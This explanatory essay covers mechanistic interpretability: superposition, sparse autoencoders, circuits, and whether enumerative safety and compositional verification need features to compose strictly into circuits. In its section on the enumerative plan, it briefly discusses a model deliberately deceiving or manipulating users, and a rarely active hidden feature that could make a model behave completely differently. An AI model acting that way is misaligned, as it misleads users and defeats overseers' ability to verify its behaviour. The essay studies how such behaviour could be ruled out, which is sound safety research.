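# Do enumerative safety and compositional verification need features to compose strictly into circuits?

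## Features, circuits and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. Two proposals for showing that a network is safe build on this work. Enumerative safety would list all of a model's features to support claims about everything the model could do. Compositional verification would prove a property of the whole model from properties proved separately of its parts. Writers often describe both as if features made up circuits the way bricks make up walls, and the question is whether either proposal requires this to be true.

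### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and usually puts the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, one for each neuron. For each input, a layer with 1,000 neurons therefore produces one point in a 1,000-dimensional space called its activation space. The weights are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from input to input.

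Most current language models are transformers, a design in which layers add to a shared record. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

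h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. Attn is the output added to the stream by the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP is the output added by the layer's multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately.

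Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, layer 20 can read what layer 3 wrote even if no layer in between used it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in every weight that reads from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. Anyone looking for something meaningful in the stream therefore has to look for directions.

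### What a feature is

A feature is a unit of a network's internal representation, which researchers usually take to be a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another represents royalty. When several features are active at once, the activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the first feature's direction and x₁ is its strength.

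Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It makes three claims that it calls deliberately speculative, one of which is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. There is still no agreed definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first is any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second is any property that humans can understand, but this would exclude whatever a model has discovered and humans have not. The third, which the paper uses while admitting that it is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) counts four meanings now in use, and the dominant one is an entry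 in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a method explained below.

Another ambiguity in the word "feature" causes more confusion in arguments about safety. People use the word both for a direction inside a model and for what that direction stands for, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean a vector or a bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow terms from the philosophy of mind and call the direction the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Below, "feature" means the direction and "property" means what it stands for. Someone with a complete list of a model's features would still have to find out which property each one stands for.

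### Superposition

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. Some neurons seem to work this way, but many do not. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It responds to whiskers and shiny bonnets separately, not to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and it makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. *Zoom In* points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

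The leading explanation is superposition: a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by building a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

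h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the network. Training adjusts W and the offsets b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it represents depends on how sparse they are. If all the features are always active, it represents the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

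If the pentagon's directions each have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, trigonometry gives the interference between features. The table shows the value the network computes for each feature before applying the offset and the ReLU.

| Active at full strength | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
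| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the network can remove nearly all the false readings. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without changing the correct one, and a small negative offset removes much of the 0.31 that leaks into the two neighbours. The offset also reduces the correct reading, so the trained network compensates by making its directions slightly longer. In the second row, these corrections fail because directions 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along direction 2, so the network's strongest output is for a feature that is absent.

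This works when features are rarely active, because the case in the second row then seldom occurs. In one version of the experiment, the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, and the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. If the features are independent, two or more are active together on only about 2.3% of inputs. Representing three extra features helps the network on all the other inputs and hurts it on these few, where it confuses them. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between feature benefit and interference. They also note that a purely linear network, without the ReLU, never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out the leakage.

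Overlaps between features can be much smaller in high-dimensional spaces than a two-dimensional example suggests. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues also got a toy network to compute absolute values with superposed features, as well as store the features. They suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. This is the attractive version of the brick picture, since the bricks would exist and merely be hard to see. But it is a conjecture, and they said it was "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove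 it, because they can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

In a real model nobody knows the matrix W beforehand, so if features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the activation vector h at a chosen place, such as the residual stream after some layer. The autoencoder turns each h into a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z, which together are called the dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the matrix of dictionary directions and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. The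 first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions. They then label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Sparse autoencoders have produced millions of entries from a single model, but researchers disagree about whether those entries are the units the model computes with.

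### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together perform some function. *Zoom In* describes a car detector, a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of the convolutional network InceptionV1, which draws on features in earlier layers, including a wheel detector and a window detector. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every place in the image, so the connection between two detectors is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one when it is found at that position. The car detector responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and to windows in the upper part. A person who knows what the earlier features detect can use the weights to work out what the later one detects.

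Such cases suggest that features build up into circuits, because the parts can be named without reference to the car and the weights combine them as a person would. Olah and colleagues found the same pattern at other depths, tracing circles to curves, and dog heads to eyes, snouts and fur. Since each detector is itself a feature, later layers can use it as a part. For curve detectors, they also set all the weights by hand from their own account of the circuit, and the hand-made neurons behaved much like the trained ones, which is strong evidence for that circuit.

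This is weaker evidence about networks in general, because the examples are a few well-behaved ones from a single vision model. Even the curve circuit has many smaller weights whose role its discoverers said they did not understand. The next layer after the car detector has no pure car detector of its own, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together, which is the same tradeoff as in the pentagon example.

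The reviews of 2025 and 2026 treat the feature, no longer the neuron, as the standard unit of analysis. They treat a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, though its nodes may now be whole attention heads or layers as well as features. The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of circuit discovery: finding the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a collection of prompts, and tracing how features led to a particular output on a single prompt. A circuit of the second kind describes one run of the model, and showing that the model does the same thing on other prompts takes further work.

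### Ablation

Researchers check whether a part of a model matters by removing it, which is called ablation. They run the model on a set of prompts, set the chosen neuron, feature or attention head to zero or some other fixed value, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and compare the outputs with those of the intact model.

Suppose that some direction is active whenever a chatbot refuses a request. This correlation doesn't show that the direction causes refusal, since an earlier layer might cause both. If ablating the direction reduces refusals, then intervening there does change refusal. Joshi and colleagues limit that conclusion to the prompts tested and the kind of removal used. The result doesn't justify calling the direction *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same effect on new kinds of prompt. A null result needs similar care, since a model may have several mechanisms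 for one behaviour, and removing one of them can leave the output much as it was.

Superposition makes it harder to remove one feature without affecting others. In the pentagon, deleting everything along direction 1 also cuts the reading for feature 3, when feature 3 is active alone, to about a third of its proper strength. Subtracting only feature 1's contribution, x₁W₁, avoids this but requires knowing x₁, which for a real model has to come from a dictionary. Overlaps can be much smaller in a real model's thousands of dimensions than in the pentagon, but there are also far more features to overlap.

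## The two safety plans, step by step

Testing can show that a model behaved well on the inputs somebody tried, but both safety plans aim at a claim about every input the model could receive. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about his work at the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2023) gives a rough form of this claim, which is that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. Nobody can check this input by input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Machine learning usually considers averages over a collection of inputs, but Olah notes in the essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that safety depends on the worst case, including on inputs unlike those in training. Both plans therefore start from the model's weights, which are finite and can be inspected.

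### The enumerative plan

Elhage and colleagues sketched this plan near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted some way to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and they admitted that it was unclear how anyone might show this. They gave their suggestion in a paragraph and a footnote, which one can spell out as five steps:

- E1: List every feature in the model.
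- E2: Say what each feature represents or does.
- E3: Identify the circuits that matter for safety.
- E4: Show that no feature of the harmful kind takes part in those circuits.
- E5: Conclude that the model will not behave harmfully on any input.

E1 is attractive because a person with the full list could make statements beginning "for every feature". Elhage and colleagues call this a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation. The hope is that a claim about millions of features can stand in for a claim about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts. A full list might also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

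Superposition makes the list hard to get. Without it, one could list the neurons or, in the residual stream, find a meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next one in what remains. When directions overlap, as in the pentagon, each removal damages features not yet found. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that produces the full list a "solution to superposition", and they consider three kinds. The first is to train models without superposition, which in their toy networks requires only a penalty on the hidden layer's activations. They expected this to greatly reduce a real model's performance. The second is to train the model as usual and find the directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do. The third is to train a model with somewhat less superposition and then look for its directions. It is doubtful that any such list could be complete,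 since a network might also store features in ways that a search for directions would miss, as the London alignment company Conjecture warned in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022).

E2 then requires a description of every entry. In his essay, Olah hopes that features come in families, as curve detectors do, where each member detects a different orientation. A researcher could then describe each family once and name the variable that distinguishes its members. Other AI systems could also write the descriptions, but Olah worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI.

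The descriptions have to be very exact to support a claim about all inputs. *Zoom In* gives seven separate arguments that its curve detectors detect curves, but still could not fully exclude "some rare secondary case" in which the neurons respond to something else. A rare exception hardly matters for most purposes, but E5 requires that there be no exceptions.

Elhage and colleagues argue in a footnote that the plan cannot stop after E2 by checking that the list has no feature for deceptive behaviour, because they expect any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can summarise *Othello*, for example, needs some way of representing Iago's lies. The plan must instead establish whether the model uses the same features when it reports to a user on its own work. They therefore prefer the claim that "deceptive behavior" features do not participate in "circuits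 X, Y and Z".

Elhage and colleagues do not say which circuits X, Y and Z are. Conjecture gives a slightly different version, in which no features with property X participate in circuits that violate property Y. This makes E3 harder, because checking it requires finding every circuit that violates Y, anywhere in the model. Elhage and colleagues' version requires finding only three named circuits, but someone then has to argue that these are the right three.

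Even if E1 to E4 all succeed, E5 does not follow from them, because E4 is about features and circuits, and E5 is about behaviour. The argument needs a bridge between the two:

Whenever the model behaves harmfully on an input, some feature of the harmful kind takes part in circuit X, Y or Z on that input.

With this premise the argument is valid. If the model behaved harmfully on some input, a harmful feature would take part in one of the three circuits, which E4 rules out. But E1 to E4 don't establish the premise. It would be false if the harm came through a fourth circuit, or from a combination of features that each looked harmless.

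Elhage and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They found that features which tend to be active together are often at right angles to each other, so a researcher might understand a model on a narrow range of inputs without dealing with superposition. They thought this would probably not be enough for safety, which needs explanations that hold across the full range of inputs and outside it.

The word "deliberately" also narrows what the plan could show. A model could recommend a fatal dose of a drug out of ignorance, without using any deception feature. Olah thinks that considering only deliberate failures makes the problem slightly easier, but says it is very unclear how to express "deliberate" in a formal claim. E5 as written has no such restriction, so it is a stronger claim than the plan's proposers were hoping for.

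### The name and the standing of the idea

Conjecture used the phrase "enumerative safety" in November 2022, two months after *Toy Models* appeared, and attributed the hope to researchers at Anthropic. The part of *Toy Models* that proposes the plan does not use the phrase. Conjecture's post summarises discussions among interpretability researchers, so they were probably using the phrase in conversation before it appeared in print. Ten months later, Cunningham and colleagues credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), as Smith also does in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an "ambitious dream" of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and "thereby" guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things such as deceiving people.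 The inference marked by "thereby" requires E3, E4 and the missing premise.

Conjecture's post also mentions a looser approach, which is to check random samples of a model's components for anything concerning. This would be useful, but it could not establish E4. If 100 of a dictionary's million entries were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 entries would contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

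Olah, the plan's best-known advocate, calls it a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working, and uses it as a distant goal to steer research by. The plan would require progress on superposition. It would also require progress on scale, because the circuits that researchers understand are tiny and the models are enormous. In his talk, Olah is more optimistic about scale than about superposition. He worries that, because of superposition, a model might contain a feature that is active so rarely that nobody notices it, but that makes the model behave completely differently when it is active.

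Some researchers have since moved away from goals of this kind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind no longer pursues complete understanding of a model and now prefers work that it can test on today's systems. One of his reasons is a case from Anthropic in which steering a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This judgement about which research is likely to be useful is some evidence that E1 and E2 are further from completion than they seemed in 2022, but it doesn't affect whether the later steps would follow if someone completed E1 and E2.

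### The verification plan

The other plan combines an idea from interpretability with the older computer science goal of proving that a system will behave as required.

The interpretability part goes back to *Zoom In*, which raised concerns about standards of evidence because it is very hard to make true and exact statements about the behaviour of a whole network. Small circuits are easier, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and can be proved wrong. If the circuit is small enough, questions about its behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. But a statement about a dozen features covers very little of what a model does. *Zoom In* suggested that, with enough effort, people could break statements about the model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which might then serve as an "epistemic foundation"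 for interpretability.

Olah's essay defends this approach with an example of the opposite one going wrong. Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to have a dog-head detector and looks for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations. In the layer just before the real detector, the network's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very accurately. The probe therefore finds a "dog-head feature" in a layer that may be better described as having only the parts. Someone who started from the weights could see the difference. Olah wants researchers to be able to return to this level when they need to check a claim. He doesn't expect them to do all their work there, just as mathematicians don't write every argument out from the axioms.

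This is an argument for grounding claims about a model in its circuits, which is a much weaker requirement than proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements specified by humans, and they argue that no other path guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They accept that a world without proofs might be safe, but worry that people in it could not be extremely confident of that in advance.

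They start from the premise that an AI system's computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions. They hold that one can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define exact limits on those actions, which they call guardrails. Given such limits, one can prove whether an action stays within them, and they expect advances in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to make such proofs increasingly routine. The claim about social systems is the hardest to accept. A proof that a message will not mislead its reader would need an exact model of the reader, and the proof could be no more reliable than that model.

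Put together, these ideas suggest the following plan, although neither *Zoom In* nor Tegmark and Omohundro set it out in this form:

- V1: Split the network into parts.
- V2: Write a specification for each part, meaning an exact statement of what it must do for all inputs of a stated kind.
- V3: Prove that each part meets its specification.
- V4: Combine the specifications into one for the whole network.
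- V5: Show that the combined specification implies the safety property.

A very small network is enough to show the whole procedure. It takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the safety property is that its output b never exceeds 5. It has two parts:

Part A: a = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Part B: b = 3a + 1

The specification for part A is that if x and y are between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1. This is easy to prove because x + y is at most 2, so x + y − 1 is at most 1, and a ReLU never gives a negative number. The specification for part B is that if a is between 0 and 1, then b is at most 4. Part A guarantees what part B assumes, so the two specifications combine into one for the whole network: if x and y are between 0 and 1, then b is at most 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the safety property holds. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of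 them.

V4 can fail even when every part meets its specification. Suppose the specification for part B covered only values of a up to 0.5. Part B could still meet it, but the specification would not cover the case where x and y are both 1 and part A outputs 1. Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning, a set of rules for matching what each part guarantees to what its neighbours assume.

In this example V5 is trivial, because the safety property is a limit on a number. For a property such as "never manipulates the user", someone would first have to define manipulation exactly, in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Olah has the same difficulty with "deliberate", and a better understanding of the network's parts would not remove it.

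Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a route that would avoid most of the plan, in which even an inscrutable AI system is required to provide a safety proof for each action it recommends. The proof would be about the action, so the network that recommended it could stay unexplained. One can therefore accept their general case for verified AI without thinking that anyone needs to split a network into parts and verify them. V1 to V5 are for people who want a guarantee about the network itself.

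How close such a guarantee is depends on the tools for explaining networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, concludes that the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvement, and that many open problems must be solved before most of the hoped-for benefits can be achieved. Researchers have used mechanistic explanations to construct proofs about some small transformers, but these models are a long way from the systems Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

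### Which steps mention composition

Only some of the ten steps say anything about how parts make up wholes.

| Step | Does it mention composition? | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | No | The model and its features |
| E2 | No | Each feature and what it represents or does |
| E3 | Yes | Circuits and the features in them |
| E4 | Yes | Harmful features and the chosen circuits |
| E5 | No, but it needs a further premise about all inputs | The chosen circuits and the model's behaviour |
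| V1 | Only in that the parts must add up to the network | The network and its parts |
| V2 | No | Each part and what it must do |
| V3 | No | Each part and its specification |
| V4 | Yes | The parts' specifications and the whole network's |
| V5 | No | The whole network's specification and the safety property |

The pentagon network from the toy experiments shows how far one can get with E1 and E2 alone. We know its five features and what each one stands for because the experimenters chose them, and we can state all of this without mentioning a circuit. Circuits can still be useful as evidence in E2. One of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* that certain neurons detect curves is that later features which use them detect curved things, such as circles and spirals. But the conclusion is about the neurons themselves, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever identified a circuit.

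E3 and E4 require composition, since identifying a circuit means saying which features are in it, but the relation they rely on is modest. E4 involves determining whether a feature takes part in a given circuit. That question has an answer for each circuit even if the feature takes part in twenty of them and has a different effect in each.

In the verification plan, "composition" instead means V4, the inference from statements about parts to a statement about the whole, and the parts need not be features or circuits. Each layer's output feeds later layers, so an engineer could split the network between any two layers and write a specification for each part without identifying any features. Specifications for such large blocks might be very hard to write or prove, which is a reason to want smaller parts that people understand. If those parts are circuits, as *Zoom In* suggests, then how circuits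 relate to features starts to matter. Two circuits that share a feature are not fully separate, so a specification for one may have to account for what the other is doing.

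## What strict composition means and how it can fail

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also defines a circuit as features linked by weights. This definition doesn't specify how features make up a circuit. It would allow a feature to do different things in different circuits, or a circuit to use different features on different inputs. The comparison with bricks rules out both, because a brick does the same job in every wall and a wall keeps the same bricks. It also implies that no feature contains a circuit, since no brick contains a wall.

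### Three conditions

Strict composition combines three conditions:

- Fixed parts: each circuit consists of one set of features, which is the same for every input.
- Fixed roles: each feature has one role, which is the same in every circuit it belongs to.
- Fixed ranking: features always rank below circuits.

A made-up image classifier with three features and two circuits shows that these conditions are separate. Each table cell gives what a feature's activity signals in one circuit.

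| | Car circuit | House circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | A wheel | Not a part |
| Feature 2 | A window | A window |
| Feature 3 | Not a part | A door |

This network meets all three conditions. Feature 2 belongs to both circuits, but it signals a window in each. The next table shows the network changed in four ways.

| Change | Car circuit | House circuit | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role, several realisers | 1 as wheel and 2 as window, or 1 as wheel and 3 as door | 2 as window and 3 as door | Fixed parts |
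| One part, several roles | 1 as wheel and 2 as window | 2 as chimney and 3 as door | Fixed roles |
| Both at once | 1 as wheel and 2 as window, or 1 as wheel and 3 as door | 2 as chimney and 3 as door | Fixed parts and fixed roles |
| No consistent ranking | 1 as house and 2 as window | 2 as window and 3 as car | Fixed ranking |

In the "several realisers" row, the network can still detect a car whose windows are outside the picture, because it can use a door instead. A parts list based only on pictures with windows would be correct for those pictures but incomplete for the rest.

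In the "several roles" row, feature 2 responds to any dark rectangle. The car circuit uses it to detect windows, and the house circuit uses it to detect chimneys. Relabelling the feature "dark rectangle" would give it a single role, but that label leaves out what the feature contributes to either circuit. Whether a feature has one role or two depends partly on how finely one describes roles. Realisation is many-to-many when a feature can have several roles and a role can also be realised by several features.

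The last row needs a rule for ranking. Suppose a circuit ranks above the features in it, and a feature ranks above the circuit that computes it. Feature 1 is the output of the house circuit, and the car circuit uses it because cars are often parked outside houses. Feature 3 is the output of the car circuit, and the house circuit uses it for the same reason. The car circuit then ranks above feature 1, which ranks above the house circuit, which ranks above feature 3, which ranks above the car circuit. The car circuit would have to rank above itself, so no ranking is possible.

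Sharing a feature between circuits does not cause this problem. We can rank any collection of parts and wholes by giving rank 0 to whatever has no parts and giving everything else a rank one higher than its highest-ranked part. This works unless there is a loop, where something is part of itself through a chain of parts. In the original network, all the features get rank 0 and both circuits get rank 1. Feature 2 has links to two circuits, but this creates no loop, just as the letter "a" ranks below words even though it occurs in thousands of them. Every row of the second table except the last is also free of loops. Many-to-many realisation makes parts lists and labels unreliable, but it does not affect the ranking.

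The fixed-ranking condition is hard to meet even without a loop, because of the word "always". The car detector in InceptionV1 ranks above the circuit that computes it and below any later circuit that uses it. So the best-known example of features building up into a circuit breaks the condition as worded, although each particular part still ranks below its whole.

### Three relations that "compose" can mean

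Three different relations hold in the car circuit. The wheel feature is part of the circuit. Its activity causes the car feature, in a later layer, to become active. The circuit as a whole realises the role of detecting cars. The philosopher Craver (2015) distinguishes these relations in *Levels*, a study of what scientists mean by levels.

A part contributes to what its whole does, but the whole can change while that part's contribution stays the same. A kidney can work normally while another organ upsets the body's fluid balance. A cause must be distinct from its effect. The retina sends signals to the visual cortex, for example, but is not part of it. A role and its realiser are the same thing under two descriptions. The average kinetic energy of a liquid's molecules realises its temperature, so the temperature is not a further effect of their motion.

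*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates roles and realisers with a cash register. The register's function is addition, but it could represent numbers in decimal or binary and run on mechanical or electronic parts. An engineer can replace the mechanism and keep the addition, but cannot change what the register computes without changing something in how it works.

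The difference between parts and causes matters for networks because two features can combine in either way. The vector for a red circle may be the sum of a direction for red and a direction for circles, so both features are literally parts of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a causal combination. An attention head brings together features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and an MLP layer then activates a "higher-level" feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature has its own direction, which may have nothing in common with the two that triggered it, so "higher-level" here means further along in a causal chain.

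Ablating the wheel feature can show that it affects the car feature, but deciding whether it is *part* of the car circuit also requires saying what the circuit does. In Craver's example, a pool player's hair is part of him and he is part of a team, but his hair doesn't help the team win, while the muscles that move his arm do. Similarly, nobody can list the parts of a "refusal circuit" before saying what counts as refusing, and researchers who define refusal differently may correctly give different lists.

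### Causal order in a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to its output. However tangled the features and circuits may be, the activations in a forward pass have a definite causal order. Write h(t, ℓ) for a transformer's residual stream at token position t after layer ℓ. Then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ − 1) + g(h(1, ℓ − 1), …, h(t, ℓ − 1))

where g stands for everything the layer's attention heads and MLP add. The right-hand side contains only earlier layers, and only positions up to t. So h(s, k) can influence h(t, ℓ) only if k is less than ℓ and s is no greater than t. Every influence goes from a lower layer to a higher one, which makes a causal loop impossible.

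When the model generates text, its last layer's output at one position determines the token that enters its first layer at the next. This influence runs from a high layer to a low one, but also forward in position. If we order activations by position and then by layer, every influence in the conversation runs forward.

This order limits what a model can reuse. Beckmann and Queloz point out that an attention head in layer 3 can draw only on what the model has computed about earlier words by layer 3. If the model computes something useful about one of those words only in a later layer, the head has to compute it separately. This is one way a network could end up with two realisers for one role.

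The impossible ranking in the table must therefore come from a loop among descriptions of features, not among activations. In a run of the classifier, a weak house signal in layer 5 might strengthen a car signal in layer 8, which strengthens a second house signal in layer 11. The loop appears only if a researcher calls the signals in layers 5 and 11 by one name, "the house feature". Giving them separate names removes the loop but lengthens the list of features. The ranking of descriptions can still fail, and both safety plans work with descriptions, since E2 requires labels for features and V2 requires specifications for parts.

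### Levels and decompositions

Craver argues that levels exist only within a particular mechanism, which is a reason to doubt any general ranking of features and circuits. A cell in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, is at a lower level than the hippocampal activities it contributes to, which may be only some of them. It isn't at a lower level than a kidney, because it contributes nothing to what the kidney does. So it is false, as a general statement about mechanisms, that cells are at a lower level than organs, even though cells make up every organ.

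Craver is writing about biology, but his argument uses only the ideas of a part and a contribution, so it also applies to neural networks. "Features rank below circuits" resembles the statement about cells and organs. His argument leaves only the narrower claim that the features in a circuit rank below that circuit. This follows from calling them its parts, so it needs no experiment, and it implies nothing about other circuits.

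Craver also thinks that being at the *same* level means little. By his test, two components of a mechanism are at the same level if neither is part of the other. In the car circuit, this puts wheel detection and window detection at the same level. But if edge detection is part of window detection and not of wheel detection, then wheel detection is at the same level as both, even though edge detection is below window detection. Craver doesn't consider this a paradox, because he never wanted to divide the world into layers. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks that features form one complete layer between neurons and circuits, which could be listed.

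Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct list. They object to Sharkey and colleagues' hope of carving networks "at their joints". In biology, a neuron's firing may be a simple step in one explanation and a complex process involving ion channels in another, and neither explanation is the real one. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

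Several decompositions already exist. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one piece at a time. Researchers sorted the network's internal activity into states and modelled the network as a machine that moves from one state to another with each new piece of input. This describes the mechanism without using circuits. Even people who agree to use features may get different ones, since sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that such features are underdetermined as mechanisms.

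Under pluralism, some decompositions can still be better than others. Craver imagines dividing his dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. These pieces don't correspond to anything the dog does. Biologists instead look for parts that work with some independence and meet at causal interfaces. The same standard would exclude most ways of dividing a network, but it might leave more than one. In that case, a claim that begins "for every feature" is incomplete unless it specifies the decomposition.

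### How strict a hierarchy do Beckmann and Queloz claim?

Beckmann and Queloz describe three "hierarchically organized" types of understanding in language models, which can sound like an endorsement of strict composition. The lowest type consists of concepts, which they identify with features. The middle type consists of facts, which connect features, as when a model links the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco. The highest type consists of principles, which unify many facts and which they identify with circuits.

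However, this ranks kinds of understanding, and the lower kinds need not be parts of the higher ones. They define a circuit as a self-contained subnetwork whose parts are attention heads and MLP layers. Their main example is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the sums in its training data. With further training, it developed a circuit that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using several frequencies at once to make the answer precise. The principle behind this circuit ranks above the memorised sums because it covers all of them. But the memorised sums are not parts of the circuit, since training removed them once the circuit had formed.

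A simpler circuit in their account, the induction head, fits the fixed-parts condition badly. It completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has already occurred in a text, it makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". An attention head in an early layer marks each token with information about the token before it. A head in a later layer then attends to the token marked as coming after "Michael" and copies it. The same two heads do this for "Marie Curie" and even for random tokens, so the features they handle change with the text. To describe the circuit as a fixed set of features, one must either count a new circuit for every pair of tokens or treat the whole family of marks as one feature.

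Beckmann and Queloz also say that language models normally solve a problem with many mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 combines a mechanism that puts the sum at about 92, another that gives its last two digits as 95 and a third that gives its last digit as 5. They describe many such mechanisms as specific to a context, so the ones that matter would change with the input, which makes it harder to treat the whole bundle as a single circuit with fixed parts. They also note that a single attention head can perform several operations at once, which counts against fixed roles if heads are the parts. Their hierarchy is thus compatible with many-to-many realisation, and some of their examples suggest it.

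### Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was giving his own views, argues against an assumption he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that each direction stands for one property a person could understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the entire computation. Smith thinks there is good evidence for a weaker claim, that many interesting properties have their own directions, but he argues that finding many such directions does not show that the network uses nothing else.

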